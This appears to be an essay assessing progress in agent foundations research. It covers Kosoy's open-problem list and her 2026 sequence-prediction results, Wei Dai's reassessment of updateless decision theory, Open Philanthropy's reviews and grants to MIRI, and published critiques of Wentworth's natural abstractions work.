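- **Guarantees.** AIXI does well on average over all the worlds it considers possible, but this doesn't ensure that it does well in any particular one, such as ours.
- **Values.** AIXI cares only about what it observes, whereas people care about things they never see, such as how many strangers have malaria.
- **Point of view.** AIXI prefers simple descriptions of its own observations. Physicists prefer simple laws of nature, which can be horribly complicated to restate as a description of what reaches someone's eye.
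- **Recognizing agents.** A theory of ideal agents does not tell us which real systems are agents or what they want.

Under these headings she describes 18 research directions, many with several questions each. She often explains why an obvious answer fails. For example, an agent can't always learn quickly to do well in a world that is simple to describe. If the agent earns rewards only after it enters a 20-bit password, the password adds just 20 bits to the world's description, yet the agent needs about half a million guesses on average to find it. Kosoy suggests treating the password as a matter of luck, so that a theory of learning doesn't require an agent to find it quickly.

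Since 2023 she has added notes to the text. The table gives the most informative ones.

| Question in 2023 | Later note | Status |
|---|---|---|
| How can we measure the difficulty of learning when each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions? | "We did even better": a general theory | Solved |
| Can an agent in her physics-based framework object to the running of a computation? | A "seemingly satisfactory solution" | Solved, by her account |
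| Can an agent care about hidden facts without ruling out any possible observation, even with a finite model? | A way to construct many examples, some of them finite | Partly solved |
| What is the right general measure of difficulty in reinforcement learning? | Other researchers had made significant progress that she hadn't known about | Partly solved |
| Does an ideal agent's behavior reveal its goal? | Her conjecture is false as stated | Open in other versions |
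| How can an agent learn which features of its past matter? | Others had already studied her model under another name | Open |

Whether an agent can object to a computation matters a lot for alignment. In the original framework, an agent could want a computation to run but could never want it not to. An AI system built this way might ignore a person's wish that nobody simulate someone suffering. Around the end of 2024, Kosoy called this limitation "by far the biggest issue" with the framework and said she had a proposed solution.

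Like Byrnes, Kosoy mostly judges her own answers, but many of them are theorems or counterexamples that any mathematician can check. She set the questions before she had the answers, and she did not remove the false conjecture. Readers of MIRI's yearly scores could not have caught a mistake like that.

The notes are incomplete, though. Eleven of the 18 directions have none, and a missing note doesn't necessarily mean there has been no progress. One of the eleven is agents that learn about their own computations, on which she reported several developments at the end of 2024.

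She set no dates for solving the problems. In 2023 she was fairly optimistic that the agenda would lead to a solution to alignment, but found it "much harder to say" whether it would do so in time. She thought progress had been good for the hours people had put in, but that most of the work remained. Her own proposal for an aligned system, one that would infer what a user wants from their behavior and then pursue it, was still an informal sketch. She expected to turn it into a toy model with unrealistic assumptions, and then into one realistic enough for somebody to build in principle.

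Kosoy did announce one practical goal, to bring in more researchers. By the end of 2024, people she had mentored had published work on bargaining between agents and on the running time of programs, but she still thought a shortage of competent researchers was holding the agenda back. She also promised two papers at that time, and both have appeared. In April 2025 she announced one, on measuring difficulty, with Alex Appel as first author. The other, in her summary, is about a learner that may give several answers at once and is right if one of them is correct and none was predictably wrong.

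### One problem from 2023 to 2026

Such a list works well as a standard, as the problem of computing power shows. AIXI considers every hypothesis that a computer program can express, which is far too many to evaluate. The known efficient learners are practical only for worlds with few states, because the computation they need grows with the number of states. A world of 100 objects with two states each has 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰.

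Kosoy wanted something in between, a language that can describe complicated worlds by combining simple parts but never makes the agent's calculations unmanageable. In 2023 she listed four requirements:

1. Simpler hypotheses should get higher probability.
2. The hypotheses should be rich enough to describe the real world.
3. For each hypothesis, an agent should be able to find a nearly optimal plan in a reasonable time.
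4. An agent should be able to learn the right hypothesis efficiently, at least in worlds without irreversible mistakes.

At the end of 2024, Kosoy reported some preliminary results but said the problem was "still very much open". The first substantial result came in March 2026, when *Stringological sequence prediction I* (Kosoy, 2026) gave two algorithms that predict the next symbol of a sequence and proved limits on how many mistakes they make.

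The Thue–Morse sequence is a good test case. It starts with 0 and grows by repeatedly appending a copy of itself with every digit flipped, which gives 01, then 0110, then 01101001. It never settles into a repeating cycle, so a program that only looks for cycles will fail. Kosoy's simpler algorithm keeps a dictionary of the pairs of digits it has seen, another of pairs of pairs, and so on. To predict a digit, it looks for known blocks that match the current one so far, moving up one level at a time until nothing matches, and then takes a vote among the last candidates. When the sequence is cut into pairs, only 01 and 10 occur, so once the algorithm has seen both, it can predict the second digit of every pair correctly.

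This algorithm needs someone to choose the block size, and a bad choice can ruin its performance. The other algorithm avoids the choice by using LZ77, a compression method that replaces a repeated passage with a pointer to an earlier copy. Its guarantee uses "straight-line programs", which are lists of rules that each join shorter pieces of a sequence into a longer one. If the smallest such program for a sequence of n symbols has size m, the number of mistakes is at most a constant times m log n.

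About 40 rules, two for each doubling, are enough for the first 2²⁰ (just over a million) digits of Thue–Morse. The base-2 logarithm of n is 20, so the bound on mistakes is 40 × 20 = 800 times the constant. Doubling the length raises the 800 only to 882, whereas random guessing would add half a million mistakes. The paper compares this bound with that of a 1992 algorithm that uses a related compression method. The 1992 bound grows as n/√(log n), which is about 234,000 here, again times a constant, and it limits only how far the algorithm falls behind a certain type of rival.

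Measured against the four requirements, the algorithms favor simple hypotheses, since they make fewer mistakes on sequences with smaller programs, and they learn efficiently. But they only predict and don't act, so they don't address the requirement about planning. They also assume sequences with no randomness, which hardly describes the real world. Kosoy calls this setting a toy model. When a reader asked how well the LZ77 algorithm predicts ordinary text, she replied that she hadn't tried it and that any decent text predictor would have to handle chance. An outsider can compare the 2023 list with the 2026 theorems and see, without relying on her opinion, that the problem is partly solved.

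The paper also proves that a predictor that makes few mistakes exists for a given measure of complexity exactly when there aren't too many simple sequences. The logarithm of the number of sequences of length n with complexity at most m has to be no more than about m, apart from factors that grow very slowly. Anyone who proposes a richer language can check this condition first, although meeting it doesn't ensure that the predictor will run fast.

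When Kosoy announced the paper that April, she conceded that the most serious criticism of agent foundations was the gap between its theory and any practical algorithm. She planned, without giving dates, at least two more papers in the series, then work on agents that act, and then on agents that reason about their own computations and their place in the physical world. She wrote that by then she would arguably have solved a version of the diamond problem for agents with limited computing power, which is close to the milestone Soares had named.

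### Wei Dai's list and what dates leave out

Wei Dai's reassessment concerns updateless decision theory, which he proposed. Suppose a very reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, you get $10,000, but only if the predictor expects you would have paid on tails. Someone who has already seen tails has nothing to gain by paying. Updateless decision theory still recommends paying, because it chooses the policy that looks best before the toss, and a policy of paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950 on average.

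In September 2023, Dai wrote that this line of thought had shown decision theory to be more puzzling than anyone realized. He thought MIRI had perhaps been wrong to present its own variant as a clear advance. One of his open questions is how the theory could apply to people. An agent in the theory knows its own source code, so the link between its choice and another agent's is a well-defined mathematical problem, but people have no such code to consult. Another is MIRI's old question of what would happen if a program did something it does not in fact do. As far as Dai knew, nobody had a definitive solution to any of the problems he listed, and most were wide open. By then he had mostly stopped working on decision theory and moved on to studying how philosophy makes progress.

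He had no deadline to miss because he had never promised anything by a set date. His disappointment is more credible than praise would have been, since he was judging a theory he had invented. Anyone who disagrees with his assessment can rebut it by pointing to a solution.

MIRI had scored decision theory at or near "modest" every year from 2015 to 2018. Dai's list and these scores can both be right, because researchers can have new insights every year without finishing any problem, but readers could not tell from the scores whether any had been finished. A list of problems shows what researchers have finished, which attempts were wrong, and where a newcomer could start.

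Kosoy's report shows very little about the speed of progress. Her notes are undated, so a reader who wants to know how long a question stayed open has to look up when the papers came out. Counting the solved questions doesn't help much either, because some are far harder than others and the list keeps growing. She has already added an approach to bargaining between agents that did not exist when she wrote the report. Byrnes's reviews make it easy to see that 2025 went slowly but, unlike Kosoy's report, they don't show how much of the alignment problem is left.

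Researchers could easily date each note and say once a year which problems they expect to close next. Kosoy ended her 2023 report with "See you all in 2028", adding "I hope..." in a footnote. If she publishes her next report then, readers can use the same 18 directions to see what ten years of work since the original agenda has settled.

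## What funders and other researchers concluded about the same work

Most assessments of MIRI's and the independent theorists' work are their own, but outsiders have closely examined some of the same results. Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI's papers in 2016, before deciding how much money to give it, and four researchers published criticisms of Wentworth's mathematics in 2023. They were all less impressed than the theorists. Some of them also disagreed with the theorists about which problems matter, but that is little evidence of whether the research is going well.

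### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI

Open Philanthropy found MIRI's research especially hard to evaluate, so it asked MIRI for five results from the previous 18 months that MIRI considered particularly noteworthy. Open Philanthropy asked for a selection that favored newer staff, because it wanted to know what an extra researcher would contribute, and it avoided older work that its adviser Paul Christiano might have helped with. MIRI later pointed out that Open Philanthropy had left out the only candidate paper that MIRI had written for academics.

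MIRI had written up four of the five results, and two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers read each of them. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student. Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, wanted the academics to judge whether the results were new, difficult and significant. He asked the advisers how far the results advanced MIRI's agenda, whatever they thought of it. He also asked them how much the risk from AI would fall if more work of this kind were done. His colleague Daniel Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda.

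Most reviewers thought the work was technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy likened the five results to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision, and its advisers thought a supervised student would do substantially better. It concluded that MIRI had made "relatively limited progress" and, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risk compared with other research it could support.

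Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 anyway. It had considered $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. Several of its reasons for giving anything had little to do with the papers. For example, MIRI had been early to describe the alignment problem in detail, and its senior staff had put a lot of time into the review. Open Philanthropy also doubted its own verdict, because few people were clearly qualified to assess the work. Christiano had thought about these problems longer than the other advisers, and he tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI.

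### Whether the reviewers saw logical induction

MIRI scored its progress on logical uncertainty as "sizable", the top mark, for both 2015 and 2016. The 2016 score was mainly for logical induction. Logical induction was one of the five results, but no outside academic reviewed it, because MIRI had not written it up and asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. MIRI presented it in person to Dewey and Christiano, who each wrote a review. Good Ventures, the foundation that works with Open Philanthropy, dates the award to August 2016 on its page *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support*. MIRI released the paper the following month. Open Philanthropy wrote that it would remain very uncertain about the result until it could study a finished paper, so its review does not contradict MIRI's score for 2016.

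The review conflicts with the score for 2015. MIRI gave that score largely for "Inductive Coherence" and "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays", which split logical uncertainty into two halves. Outside academics were not impressed by either paper, but they reviewed each on its own, and MIRI was interested in how the two related.

Before the reviews began, Beckstead asked Soares to predict them. Soares sent the funder his predictions in advance, with probabilities, which his yearly forecasts lacked. The table gives his predictions for the outside academics alongside Open Philanthropy's summary of what reviewers thought.

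| Result | Bad | Middling | Good | Reviewers' opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% | 60% | 20% | Nontrivial but unimpressive |
| "Asymptotic Convergence" | 35% | 57% | 8% | Nontrivial but unimpressive |
| "Optimal Predictors", a draft by Kosoy | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed |
| "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" | 25% | 65% | 10% | Technically impressive |
| Logical induction | – | – | – | No outside review |

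Soares predicted the reviews fairly well. He expected a lukewarm response to the first two papers, and he was very unsure about Kosoy's draft, on which the reviewers disagreed. He was clearly wrong about the last paper, a machine-checked proof about how one reasoning system can trust another. Its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have done the work.

That paper, which the reviewers admired most, belongs to Vingean reflection, an area MIRI scored only 3 for 2015, lower than logical uncertainty. The reviewers and MIRI probably differed because the reviewers could judge how hard a proof was, while MIRI scored how much the work mattered. Yudkowsky had warned Open Philanthropy about this before the reviews. He wrote that hard-looking proofs are a sign that researchers are still "flailing around", and that ideas people can use in a safe AI system will probably have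 simple cores that a reviewer thinks anyone could have found. If he is right, a funder can't learn much from whether reviewers admire a paper.

### MIRI's reply and the charge of unfairness

MIRI had also predicted that, whether or not it had made substantial progress, reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for. On that view, lukewarm reviews are little evidence of failure. A skeptical commenter on MIRI's 2016 fundraising post doubted that experts could need so much explanation, particularly since several of the people involved at Open Philanthropy had worked with MIRI before.

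The reviews were most useful on technical details. One academic found gaps in the proof of the main theorem in "Asymptotic Convergence" and wrote that nobody could yet establish whether the results were valid, though they suspected the authors could fix it with considerable effort. Soares, who had written beforehand that he would be quite surprised if anyone called this result incorrect, conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and his colleague Jessica Taylor posted clarifications.

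Other objections were about MIRI's aims. One adviser preferred research such as the work on Q-learning, a popular way to train a system with rewards. Researchers found that Q-learning makes systems systematically too optimistic about their situation, then developed a version that corrects this. Soares agreed that such work was valuable but expected machine learning researchers to do it without MIRI. He thought most of the disagreement came down to how hard it is to align a very capable system without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and whether basic research can change what kind of advanced AI people build first.

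A donor who knew mathematics PhD students at Oxford called Open Philanthropy's assessment of MIRI's progress "quite unfair". The donor found it plausible that MIRI's output matched that of the most talented of these students, and thought Open Philanthropy's wording suggested a much lower bar. They also argued that sometimes the hard part is stating a problem precisely, after which the solution looks easy, and that students progress quickly in an established field because others have already laid its foundations. This is a good objection to the comparison with a student, but it does not show that MIRI had stated the right problems. The donor was not convinced that MIRI's agenda was what AI safety needed.

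### Dewey's estimates

In 2017, Dewey published his own analysis of "highly reliable agent design", the part of MIRI's agenda that included all five results. This research aims at a complete and principled description of how an ideal AI system should reason and make decisions. Dewey agreed with much of the case for it, including that some mistakes in designing a very advanced system would be catastrophic.

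But he thought there was only about a 25 percent chance that the work would be applicable to advanced AI systems. He knew of no case where anyone had used a complete set of axioms for an AI system to predict or fix a problem in it. The closest example was AIXI, and his best evidence of its practical value was that two accomplished researchers had told him it inspired them.

His estimate of how much the work would help was lower still. He also counted the lack of support from AI researchers against it. Given both concerns, he put the chance that a mature version would significantly help people build aligned systems at about 20 percent if there were little other alignment research. He expected other research to succeed, especially on training AI systems to reason from human examples, so he lowered this to about 10 percent, which he considered the relevant number for a funder. Both figures are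 conditional on researchers finishing the theory, so faster progress at MIRI would not have raised them.

Other AI researchers took up two of MIRI's topics, value specification and error tolerance, which Open Philanthropy's advisers had consistently found more promising than the others. MIRI had rated its own progress lowest in these two areas.

Dewey was fairly sure that MIRI's work on decision theory was a very significant advance in philosophy, mainly because he had talked to a few philosophers who had studied it seriously. It had few advocates among philosophers in general, which he attributed to social dynamics and poor communication. He did not explain the lack of support for the rest of the agenda this way, because even the AI researchers who had looked at it closely were mostly unconvinced.

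He also said that somebody applying a theory of this kind to an existing AI system would be most likely to change his mind. In 2016, Open Philanthropy's advisers had agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, all the most capable AI systems use deep learning, so that warning looks more relevant.

### How the funder's view changed

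The skeptical commenter had bet $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI would not be more favorable, and lost. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* announced a grant of $3.75 million over three years. The main reason for the grant was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher regarded as outstanding in the field. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of that standing as excited about MIRI's technical work. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) quoted this explanation at length.

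This is the best outside support for MIRI's score for 2016, but it comes from one reviewer, whom Open Philanthropy did not name. A funder that consults enough experts will eventually find one who is enthusiastic. Open Philanthropy was still skeptical that the research was valuable, based on the balance of its advisers' opinions. But it now thought there was a much more robust case that the research had "a nontrivial chance" of turning out to be extremely valuable, which is enough for a funder willing to take risks.

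Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $2.65 million in 2019. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* says that Open Philanthropy saw the basic pros and cons much as before and that a committee set the amount by combining its members' judgments. Open Philanthropy added $7.7 million in 2020, bringing the total for its four grants to about $14.6 million. It did not say that the size of the grants reflected a large improvement in MIRI's research, and from 2018 MIRI kept most of its new results private. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had expected to reassess MIRI in more depth within about two years, but its note on the 2019 grant does not mention a reassessment.

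### Soares's review of Wentworth

Soares reviewed Wentworth's work in *A rough and incomplete review* (2023), seven years after answering MIRI's reviewers. He shared Wentworth's hope that humans and very capable AI systems might have some concepts in common, and had tried another way of pursuing it without success. He questioned Wentworth online and for much of a 36-hour journey. Soares praised Wentworth's intuitions but called his technical ideas "oversold and underwhelming".

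Wentworth claimed that markets are a better model of intelligence than single agents. Suppose someone offers Alice and Bob a deal in which Alice loses $1 and Bob gains $3, and then offers the same deal with the roles reversed. If both must agree, Alice blocks the first deal and Bob the second, though the two deals together would leave each of them $2 better off. Wentworth considered such missed gains a real feature of collective agents. Soares answered that two capable reasoners would accept both deals or compensate each other, and Wentworth seemed to change his mind immediately.

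Soares's main objection was to a theorem about what information survives repeated forgetting. In the theorem's setup, someone knows many variables, such as the widths of all the windows in a city, and repeatedly forgets one at random and guesses it again from the others. Information that is never lost is a candidate for a natural abstraction. But the theorem holds only for infinitely many variables, and Soares could not find a version that worked for a finite number. "There are only finitely many windows!" he protested. Physicists often use equations that work in finite cases and ignore what happens at infinity, but this theorem has the opposite limitation.

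Soares also criticized Wentworth's generalization of the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, which describes systems that have a short summary. He wanted to know why so many things in the world have short summaries, but the theorem assumes that they do. Wentworth agreed that this was a big gap and that he had not paid enough attention to it.

In the discussion of the review, Wentworth said he had been unusually optimistic about his mathematics when he and Soares talked, and had "definitely underestimated" how hard it would be to extend the results to finite approximations. He doubted that this fully explained their disagreement. Another participant, who asked Wentworth about his progress every month or two, did not feel misled at all, because Wentworth usually answered that he had nothing that would definitely convince them.

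Natural latents largely answer the objection about infinity, because they need only two observed variables. The other objection still partly holds, because the theorem about natural latents establishes what follows if one exists, but not why windows or trees should have one.

### The critique by Lang, Chan and Jenner

Leon Lang, Lawrence Chan and Erik Jenner published a longer critique in 2023, which Soares thought was better than his own. They met Wentworth to check that they understood him, and showed him a draft. They split his hypothesis into nine claims and wrote the first full proofs of the Telephone Theorem and the generalized Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, about a year and a half after he published the theorems.

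The critics also reported a mistake that readers of Wentworth's 2022 update could not have known about. The update mentioned a proof that would have connected the second theorem to natural abstractions. Wentworth told the critics that the proof was wrong and that he now thought there was an 80 percent chance the whole statement was false.

Wentworth had written that the core theory was "80% nailed down". The critics disagreed because they thought several open questions belonged to the core. One was how minds represent information. If someone scrambles a message with a code that is easy to apply but practically impossible to reverse, the result still contains all the original information, but nobody can use it. Similarly, two minds might have the same information about trees in forms that nobody can translate between. Wentworth totally agreed, and said this had been his main work for the past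 month. The question was still on his list of open questions at the end of 2025.

The critics also showed that the answer can depend on how someone describes the system. Suppose two particles stay within a millimeter of each other, but the pair could be anywhere in a room. If we know one particle's position, we know almost exactly where the other is, so the two positions share a lot of information. But we could also describe the pair by its midpoint and the gap between the particles, which may share none. Wentworth replied that physical influences are local, so the natural variables are the states of small patches of space. One critic was not convinced, since physicists often find it reasonable to describe many particles by their center of mass. Another critic has since argued that even the step from molecules to temperature involves an observer's choice of which details to ignore.

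A third gap was that a theorem about what survives at infinite distance leaves out most of the concepts people use. The speed of a turning gear, for example, matters to someone a few feet away but not to anyone in another galaxy. Wentworth agreed with this point too.

The three critics found it worrying that Wentworth had run no major experiments almost two years after announcing a project to test his hypothesis. He answered that he was trying to find the truth quickly, not to produce results that were easy to defend, and that he ran experiments when they helped him do so. He thought making an idea fully precise before finding the right version of it wasted effort. This is a sensible way to explore, but it can lead to mistaken claims, as it did when he told readers about a result whose proof turned out to be wrong. One of the critics later wrote that they still stood by the critique but regretted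 not making it clearer that they found Wentworth's writing about his agenda "wildly more optimistic" than their own views.

### Objections to the 2025 update

One reader of John Wentworth's 2025 update commented that he did not seem to be making much progress relative to how close he had said he was. The reader was comparing his progress with his 2024 estimate of how much more productive he and Lorell needed to become. The reader had not followed the research in detail since summer 2024, so the comment is weak evidence about Wentworth's latest work.

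The reader thought Wentworth was leaping from a few observations to the most general principles, as Francis Bacon had accused Aristotle's followers of doing. For example, natural latents seemed not to distinguish a particular object, such as one tree, from a category, such as trees in general, although linguists treat this distinction as basic. The reader recommended studying many particular words in detail before looking for a general theory.

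They also doubted that love and humor are natural concepts for a mind built differently from ours. This would be a serious problem for Wentworth's plan even if he is right about gases and trees, because human values depend heavily on such concepts.

Another reader thought that Wentworth and Lorell had understood some "extremely toy cases" a little better, and that the two believed they were close to a definitive theory of concepts. This reader compared asking for the formula for good concepts to asking for the formula for a strong economy. The reader guessed that about 10,000 people in history had contributed at least as much to our understanding of concepts, and later said they could be persuaded that it was more like 1,000. The first reader strongly disagreed with the higher figure. Nobody can check the number, but the argument doesn't depend on it. If concepts depend on a great many separate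 ideas, one precise theorem explains only a small part of them. Wentworth could answer that he needs only enough theory to find certain concepts in an AI system and translate them, though nobody knows whether that part can be separated from the rest.

In response to his question about why so many technical diagrams consist of boxes joined by lines, a commenter suggested that people draw only what they can follow. Nobody draws a diagram to explain why methanol freezes at −98°C and not −96°C, because it would need far too many arrows. If the commenter is right, the format may reflect the limits of human minds more than the structure of the world, and an AI system without those limits might not use it.

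There was also a technical objection to his reliance on singular learning theory. The theory's basic version describes a learner that considers every possible setting of a neural network, but real training adjusts the network a little at a time. A network can therefore learn a solution with 1,000 parts only if it can pick up the parts in small groups that each help on their own. A theory that ignores this will be wrong about which concepts a network can learn.

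### Who is able to judge

Few people can review this research well, and most of them have some connection to it. Christiano had collaborated with MIRI, which is partly why Open Philanthropy avoided MIRI's older papers. Soares shared Wentworth's hope. The academics had no such ties, but one admitted looking at several MIRI papers "not very carefully".

In the published conversation *Trying to understand John Wentworth's research agenda*, Wentworth told someone evaluating his application to the Long-Term Future Fund that close to nobody had usefully built on his technical work and that fewer than six people had usefully identified technical problems in it. This was one reason he wanted to build products. The evaluator thought six was a decent number and that publishing proofs also helps authors check their own beliefs.

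The evaluator, who was not a specialist in the theory, found a good test case. Suppose someone carves their social security number into two oak trees. An observer who may examine all the oaks except one can always recover the number, so it seems to qualify as part of the concept of an oak. Wentworth answered that a stricter condition, under which the observer must recover the number without seeing several of the trees, rules this out. He added that if someone carved the number into enough oaks, it would become part of the concept. An outsider with a simple example can therefore get a theorist to state a definition more exactly, even if the outsider can't judge whether the whole agenda is promising.

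In 2025 and 2026, nobody seems to have done a review like Open Philanthropy's. The closest is Shallow Review, which lists the people, outputs and published critiques for each research area but does not grade the results. Under natural abstractions, it lists a paper on causality and levels of abstraction by Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat, Leon Lang and others. Lang, one of the few outsiders to have checked Wentworth's proofs in full, has thus become a contributor to the field.
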